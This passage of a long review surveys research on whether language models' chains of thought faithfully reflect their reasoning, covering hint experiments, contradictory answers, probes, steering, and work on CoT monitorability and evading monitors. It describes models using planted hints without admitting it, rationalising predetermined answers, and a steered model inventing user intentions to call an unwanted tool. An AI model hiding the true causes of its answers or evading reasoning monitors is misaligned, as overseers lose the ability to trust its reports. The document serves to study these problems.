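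The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. They counted the hint as used when adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. To count as disclosing that use, the reasoning had to present the hint as part of the route to the answer, not just mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning met this standard 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

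Some answers change by chance, so not every switch to the suggested answer is due to the hint. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, 30 answers switch to the suggested option and 10 switch to either of the two remaining options. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 5 of the 30 happened by chance and the hint caused the other 25. If 10 chains of thought contain an admission of using the hint, the admission rate is 10/25, or 40%, instead of 10/30. Chen's group made a correction of this kind, though it may not account for guessing in every case.

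### The same test on newer models

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Several of the models were released in late 2025 and early 2026. In 10,276 runs, a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found that the model admitted the hint's influence in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate well, since two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 points.

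| What the hint claims | Admitted in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer database and found this answer | 79.4% |

Young's sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to position A, changed too few answers to be compared with the other five. Acknowledgement rates were highest for hints that involved cheating and lowest for those that involved social pressure. Training may have taught models to comment on unauthorised access, in which case their acknowledgement of such hints is weak evidence of how fully they report their reasons in general.

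These rates depend heavily on the measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's, and Barez and colleagues cite a third study, by Chua and Evans, that put it at 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the judges differed. Young also tried a keyword search, with a panel of three models judging the unclear cases. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place, with 68.3%, to first, with 98.9%. The search counted any mention of the professor as an admission, even if the reasoning didn't rely on the professor's opinion. The panel read only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, so it could miss later admissions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that an admission rate is not an objective property of a model. Chua and Evans used the same test on models with and without reasoning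 training, so that comparison is more reliable. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks reasoning training, admitted its hints only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 similar cases and found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

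### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might report its reasons better when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with each question in a separate conversation. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

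Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. It reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes for the same reason, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive.

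Any model will sometimes contradict itself by accident, so the researchers set three conditions for counting a pair of questions as unfaithful. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, with ten answers to each question. The model also had to favour yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors had to favour the same answer. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

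In those pairs, the wording of the question seems to trigger a yes or a no, which the reasoning then justifies. That would be close to habitual control. But changing the order of the names might instead change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the two chains used different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, in most of the unfaithful pairs. In 18% of the pairs from a typical model, the two chains used the same facts but different arguments, which different recall can't explain. Probes also detected some of the leaning toward yes or no before the reasoning began.

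The same researchers looked for faulty steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. The written argument can't have justified the answer, which the model may have guessed from the one failed case. In all three pairs of models the researchers compared, such shortcuts were less common with thinking on.

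### Leaving out a cause and having no effect

The hint test measures whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. Discussions of these results often merge this with a separate claim that the test doesn't measure, which is that the reasoning itself has no effect on the answer.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a good example of a chain of thought (CoT) that misreports where its numbers came from but still shows the calculation. The prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which makes 16. Later it writes out 16 plus 7 and answers 23. There was no dream, and the model never mentions the clue, but it writes down both the multiplication and the addition, and the addition uses the result of the multiplication.

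A hint can also work by biasing many small judgments. Suppose a model weighs seven separate considerations and picks the answer that most of them favour. If each favours option B with probability 0.4, the model picks B 29% of the time. If a professor's opinion raises that probability to 0.6, the model picks B 71% of the time. The considerations in the reasoning still decide the answer, even though the reasoning may never mention the professor.

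*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that hints usually work this way and describes an experiment that Macar and colleagues also report. The researchers collected chains in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model adopted a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the professor's answer. The hint's influence must therefore have come through the copied text. The gradual rise over the earlier sentences is better evidence of this than any rise at the end, where the chain may simply state the answer.

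Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by exchanging the reasoning from prompts with and without a hint. They looked only at cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. If P is the probability of the suggested answer,

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

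where the old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. In three small models, the professor's opinion had an indirect effect on every set of questions, often about as large as the direct one. When a data tag gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, as one would expect if the model copied the answer and then argued for it.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes Turpin's experiment to refute the view that the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. That conclusion seems premature, because the biased prompts also changed what the models wrote, and some of the bias could have reached the answer indirectly, through the reasoning.

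Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They generated 128 chains for each question and, from those that adopted the professor's answer, estimated the chance that at least one chain in a group would mention the professor. In one model, this chance rose to nearly 90% for groups of 16. They conclude that many omissions occur because the model lacks room to explain. But if each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 independent chains would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The rise shows that some chains mention the hint, not that the others were too short to do so. In the 2026 version of their paper, which adds reasoning models, they make the more modest claim that missing hint words alone don't prove reasoning unfaithful.

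Reasoning that leaves out an influence on the answer and reasoning that has no effect on the answer also tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the model initially leaned only weakly towards an answer, while reasoning that left the answer unchanged was most common when it leaned strongly. When the model leans weakly, its reasoning is more likely to change the answer, and a hint probably is too.

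### The case against treating the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. They say an explanation must be sound, affect the conclusion, and disclose all the relevant causes. The hint experiments show that models can fail to disclose a cause. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the next step without noting the correction. The written calculation is unsound and doesn't determine the answer, since anyone who followed it would get a different one.

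Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect such failures. A transformer does many calculations in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, perhaps recalling that 24 divided by 3 is 8 while also calculating it. A chain of thought presents one step after another and usually follows a single route, so it will leave out some of what happened even if nothing in training encourages concealment. This is a good argument against treating the chain as a complete record, but any summary of a complicated process leaves things out. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain can still be useful.

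They worry partly about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. For example, a doctor who reads a model's plausible diagnosis needs to know whether the model relied on the symptoms it lists or on something it left out.

### Clues that need written work

The main reply is that simple hints are the wrong test. A model can process "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, so it gains nothing by writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so. On a task with enough dependent steps, a transformer has to use its written tokens as working memory because its depth limits how many steps it can do in one forward pass, as in the five cups example. Hint experiments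 with easy questions mostly measure propensity.

METR tested the argument by making the clues harder. The researchers chose mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The model had to count the phrase's 54 characters to get the answer, 4,056. For each of 131 clues, the researchers measured how well the model could decode it without writing out its reasoning.

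They then examined 21,272 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of a model using the clue without showing its work on it or mentioning that it had used it. Across easy and hard clues, a separate model that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't.

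The first result uses a relaxed standard, which the dream about 8 times 2 would meet. When METR checked only whether the text mentioned using a clue, the models often failed to mention it, even when the clue was hard. The models also ignored many clues under ordinary prompts, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt that made them use the clues, which may also have made them more open about doing so. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the work appears in the text, but weaker evidence that models say why they are doing it.

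Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which distinguishes reasoning that does part of the computation from reasoning that only rationalises an answer. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they found that when a task is hard enough, written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model can depend on its text without writing out all the relevant computation. Korbak and colleagues concede this too, and expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more of the computation inside the network.

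The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Barez and colleagues are right that readers can't assume the chain of thought gives all the causes of an answer, but their opponents are also right that it often contains reasoning the answer depends on, especially on hard problems. For deliberation, that reasoning matters more than a full list of causes, since a person can think carefully about a decision without knowing everything that influenced it.

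### People who misreport their reasons

People also give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. This is much like Turpin's result, except that the unmentioned influence was position rather than a letter.

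Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will defend a choice they didn't make. Volunteers looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had preferred it. Volunteers missed most of the swaps, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

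Mercier and Sperber argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others, so they tend to look for reasons that support a conclusion they already hold. Reasoning still improves decisions when other people challenge those reasons. The first part of this account makes it less surprising that a chain of thought would argue for a hinted answer, but a model working alone has no one to challenge its reasons.

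The comparison shows that misreported reasons don't rule out deliberation, since otherwise few people would ever deliberate. But it gives no evidence that models deliberate, and the human examples don't favour that conclusion. People usually pick stockings or a face quickly and explain the choice afterwards. In the photograph experiment, the explanation can't have caused the choice, because the person had chosen the other face.

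A closer match in models is an explanation requested after the answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a learned pattern for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it did this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the final answer and can affect it.

A model may also follow a hint through deliberation, since a professor's opinion is good evidence for an answer and an answer key is even better. To distinguish this from habit, an experimenter could adapt outcome devaluation by keeping the professor's remark but adding that this professor has been wrong on every earlier question in the test. A model that uses the remark as evidence should stop following it immediately. If its answers still shift towards the professor's, the remark is probably triggering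 a learned response, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions the remark.

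## When the answer is settled inside the model

A model that follows the professor may have settled on the suggested answer before writing anything, or it may have reached that answer through its reasoning. The text can look the same either way, so researchers try to find when the answer becomes fixed by interrupting the model and by measuring and altering its internal activity.

### Forced answering, probes and steering

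Researchers can force a model to answer partway through its reasoning. They cut the text after a chosen sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and read the probability of each possible next token. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer changes as the reasoning proceeds. If the model would answer A after each of the first two sentences and C after each of the next eight, the answer switched at the third sentence and stayed the same through the last seven.

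To train a probe, researchers collect many responses, record a vector from inside the network at some point in each one, and label it with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest probe subtracts the average vector for one answer from the average for the other. If the average is (3, 1) for responses that end in "yes" and (1, 2) for those that end in "no", the difference, (2, −1), is the direction that separates the two answers. The probe scores a new vector by how closely it points in that direction. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which contain thousands of numbers.

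A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Steering tests for this by changing the activity along a chosen direction and checking whether behaviour changes. For example, adding (2, −1) to the average "no" vector, (1, 2), gives the average "yes" vector, (3, 1). If this makes the model output "yes" more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction does, activity along the chosen direction can influence the answer.

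Researchers often conclude that a model's answer was already settled early in the reasoning when a probe and a forced answer at that point both match the final answer, and steering can change that answer.

### Recall questions and science questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to look for performative reasoning, in which a model has internally settled on an answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. The study tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

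At each stage of the reasoning, the researchers predicted the model's final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer at that point, and by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict it from the question and the text so far. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to name an option only if the text was leaning towards one. If the probe and the forced answer match the model's final answer long before Gemini's prediction does, the network contains an answer that the text does not yet show.

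A probe applied to one token at a time did little better than guessing, with 32% accuracy on R1's MMLU-Redux responses. A more powerful probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, averaged 88% across all stages. However, such a probe might compute the answers itself. The researchers trained another on random labels, which scored 28%, but this control doesn't rule that out, because no probe could learn to answer questions from random labels. Forced answering is a better check, since it needs no trained classifier, and it gave similar results.

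To measure performativity, the researchers compared how fast the two kinds of prediction improve as the reasoning goes on:

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the text reader's accuracy|

They calculated the difference over each 5% of the reasoning and averaged the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the whole text while Gemini's rises from 10% to 90%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.80, so performativity is 0.65. If both rise from 30% to 90%, performativity is zero. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

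| Model and questions | Using the probe | Using forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was highly performative on the easier questions and hardly performative on the harder ones. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference. However, the measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the text reader throughout would give a score of zero. The score also depends on the instruction to Gemini, under which text that considers each option evenly before concluding counts as revealing nothing until the conclusion.

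Two of R1's responses illustrate the contrast. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90% from before the first word. The other question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too.

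Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU-Redux, larger models generally had more of the answer available at the start, though the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were similar. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the earlier explanation of Lanham and colleagues' results on size, that a question can require written steps in a small model but not in a large one. Full-sized R1's text also caught up with the probe sooner than the smaller models' text, so the largest model wasn't simply the most performative.

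### Changes of course

Expressions of doubt are less common when the network already holds a firm answer, which suggests they are not only a mannerism. Boppana and colleagues picked out the responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, which were 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux. In these, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%.

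A twofold difference is too small to support the researchers' claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. But a model that is internally unsure does seem to change course more often. It is less clear whether a particular "wait" marks a particular change of mind. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a sudden shift in the probe, but this link disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the doubts sometimes came before the shift, and the results changed a good deal with the size of the window.

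The probe's confidence was accurate enough to use for deciding when to stop the model. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how much accuracy a user will give up. For R1, thresholds that kept 97% of its original performance saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

### Answers readable before any reasoning

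In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of which had reasoning training, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

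The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen case that ends in "yes" higher than a randomly chosen one that ends in "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two "yes" cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two "no" cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the "yes" case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers also replaced the reasoning behind correct answers, either with dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

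| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Answers were hardest to predict on the logic questions, where written reasoning generally helped most. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 65.4% to 89.6%. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed written reasoning to reach them. Yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of these answers in every model, so the text could still change an answer the model already had.

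Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction at every generated token. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. In one case, a steered model generated the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used it to support its new answer. When a judge model classified 200 flipped answers, 47 followed from a false premise, 40 had true premises that didn't support them, and 108, more than half, had false premises that didn't support them either. Steering therefore often did general damage as well as changing the answer.

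The pushes also continued while the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some flips may therefore come from a direct push on the word "yes" or "no", without involving any earlier commitment.

GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, had a considerably lower AUC than the other models on every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect on its answers, even on anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the written text to determine their answers. The steering method may also have been too crude for this model, but the result is a reason not to assume that activity that predicts an answer also controls it.

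### Decisions about tools

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered reasoning models more successfully. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B chose to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service) or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the predictions became less accurate, but they then recovered and were nearly perfect by the end. Early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

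A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the model had decided. Some of the questions came with no tools, or only with tools that didn't fit the request, so the probe could do well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. *Why2Speak* (2026) checks for this problem in a model that could act or abstain, by comparing probes inside the network with a prediction from the input text alone. The text-only prediction had an AUC of 0.63. The probes reached only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then 0.976 at its end, which suggests that the decision formed late in that model.

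Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test set.

| Model and test set | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped none, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

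After steering, the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but concluded that the user must want the volume tool, and the model set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning included invented facts or intentions that the user hadn't expressed, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

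Steering induced 62% of the possible tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call with thinking on, but only 29% with it off. This complicates what otherwise looks like rationalisation, because thinking should have made little difference if the model had finished deciding before it reasoned. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so a plausible explanation is that longer reasoning gave the steering more chances to change the text, which then affected the decision.

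### The commitment boundary

Probes work most easily when there are only a few possible answers. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, relied on forced answering to include competition mathematics and logic puzzles with open-ended answers, as well as GPQA-Diamond. They made three reasoning models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) answer after every sentence. If p(i) is the model's confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

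rise = p(i) − p(i − 1)

Suppose confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after the next four sentences. The third sentence is the boundary because it brings the largest rise, 0.68. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer suddenly. Depending on the test set, GPT-OSS reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its reasoning tokens, while Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23%.

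Before the boundary, the models were sometimes confident in a different answer, which they later dropped. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS wrote an average of 688 tokens in these cases, compared with 306 otherwise. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to include the same discarded answers, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. This is fairly good evidence that a reasoning model can consider a candidate answer and reject it.

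The text after the boundary seemed to affect the answer much less than the text before it. Following the method of Zhao and colleagues, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

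That comparison is uneven because the researchers left the correct earlier reasoning in place when they altered the later text, but when they altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after it that might have corrected the errors. The later text did have some influence, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Some of it may also be like the check in the pencil problem, which matters only if an earlier step is wrong. The researchers warn against concluding that this text has no function.

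Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced an answer after every sentence. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But the 32% is an average over very different tasks, and the paper's title describes the results well for tool choices and badly for mathematics. Ignoring brief flips, the answer changed at least once in 76.5% of mathematics problems, 37% of search queries, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1.2% of tool choices.

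Counting the tokens after the last change also requires hindsight, because a change can only be identified as the last one when the reasoning is over. A probe could partly predict the last change. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe indicated a stable answer saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

### Tracing the calculation

Forced answers and probes track the model's answer but don't show how the network computed it. In circuit tracing, researchers break the network's activity into features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number or a rhyme, and work out which features affect which others. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked through calculations in writing.

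When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the network computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, consistent with the written steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't work out, the text described a calculation that the researchers could not find in the network. In a third case, the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The network worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The same model can therefore do the calculation it describes, invent one, or construct one to fit a suggested answer. These individual cases don't show how often each happens.

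*Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), tested whether written steps cause an answer or justify one the model already has. The researchers had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in small steps. For 111 + 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. On average, it followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

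The model followed an altered final sum only about half the time, even when it just had to copy that sum. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other cases the model had determined the answer independently of its reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because the earlier steps were still in the text and implied the correct sum.

The researchers also let the model continue freely after an edit and read 60 of the continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 13.3% it gave the right answer without acknowledging the error. In the remaining 10% it added a step that compensated for the error. For example, when an edit introduced the number 500 into the sum of 252 and 175, the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct total of 427. The added step is purely justification, since nobody would calculate the sum that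 way.

Kang and colleagues suspected that their edits were changing how the model worked. To test this, they recorded the model's attention weights on earlier tokens while it solved unedited problems, then forced it to use the same attention weights on edited problems. For one step, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. Using attention weights from other edited problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing the attention doesn't by itself explain the increase.

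The model apparently relies on the written number normally and turns to other information when the number looks wrong. Experiments that edit a model's reasoning can therefore underestimate how much the model uses it. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and addition is easy enough that the model may often not need the steps.

### Predicting an answer and deciding on it

An early prediction from a probe may reflect a leaning that the reasoning could still overturn. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, misleading reasoning overturned most of the anachronism answers. In the Python example, R1 abandoned an answer that the probe had predicted with 90% confidence.

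A probe may also detect something other than the answer. When Cox and colleagues translated their probes' directions into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". The anachronism probe may have detected that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, which is a reason for the answer rather than a decision to give it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a related problem with probing in the middle of the reasoning. If a model is about to write "Option B would mean", its activity may contain information about B whether or not it favours B.

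Forced answers can disagree with probe results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined models that wrote out calculations involving carried digits. Probes could read the carries during the reasoning, but the model's forced answer changed considerably and usually became stably correct only near the end. Forcing an answer may also push the model to settle on one when it would otherwise have continued to consider others.

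In some cases the model keeps its early answer despite contrary reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) presents preliminary evidence from an open-weight model that settled on an answer because of superficial cues in the problem, with no planted hint. The reasoning that followed was often sound and mentioned the fact that should have ruled the answer out, but the model gave the answer anyway. "Decided early" seems fair here because the model had a reason to change its answer and did not.

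Steering could test more cleanly whether the reasoning helps cause the answer if researchers applied it only at the last token before the reasoning. A changed answer then could not come from steering the answer directly. Researchers could also copy the resulting reasoning into an unsteered run. If the answer changed there too, the early state would have influenced it through the reasoning text.

An early decision isn't necessarily a habit, since goal-directed control may take only one forward pass. An experimenter could distinguish habit from goal-directed control by changing the goal stated in the prompt and checking whether the early prediction changes with it.

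### How the results vary with difficulty

In most of these studies, answers formed later when a problem required several steps. R1's performativity was far lower on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Redux. Cox and colleagues found logic answers the hardest to predict in advance, and mathematics answers changed most often in Datta and colleagues' study. However, Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on model family than on task difficulty.

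Their choice of problems probably explains much of this disagreement. They excluded every problem that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the problems that make reasoning on an easy test set look performative. Reasoning had made a difference on every remaining problem. How long a model kept writing after it had its answer still varied, and that seems to depend largely on the model.

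On hard problems, too, models can keep reasoning long after their answer last changes. Datta and colleagues tested models on GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. The models changed their answers more often than on the easier sets, but still wrote roughly 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change.

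## What models can do without writing their reasoning

A model that keeps writing long after its answer stops changing may not have needed all of that text, and on some problems it may have needed none. Researchers can check this by removing the reasoning completely. They require an immediate answer and compare the accuracy with what the model achieves when it can write first:

loss = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy without it

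Without written reasoning, Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4% on Cox and colleagues' logic questions, 24.2 points lower than with it. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the model lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

A large drop in accuracy when a model answers without written reasoning can exaggerate how much it needs that reasoning. Reasoning models are trained to write first, so they may do badly simply because they have had little practice answering immediately. Success is more informative, provided the model wrote no reasoning steps anywhere, including in its answer. It shows that the model can solve the problem without written steps, but not how it does so.

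### Measuring difficulty in human time

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, used a time horizon to measure what models can do without a chain of thought, because a score of 65% means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

Researchers usually estimate a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version is

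P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

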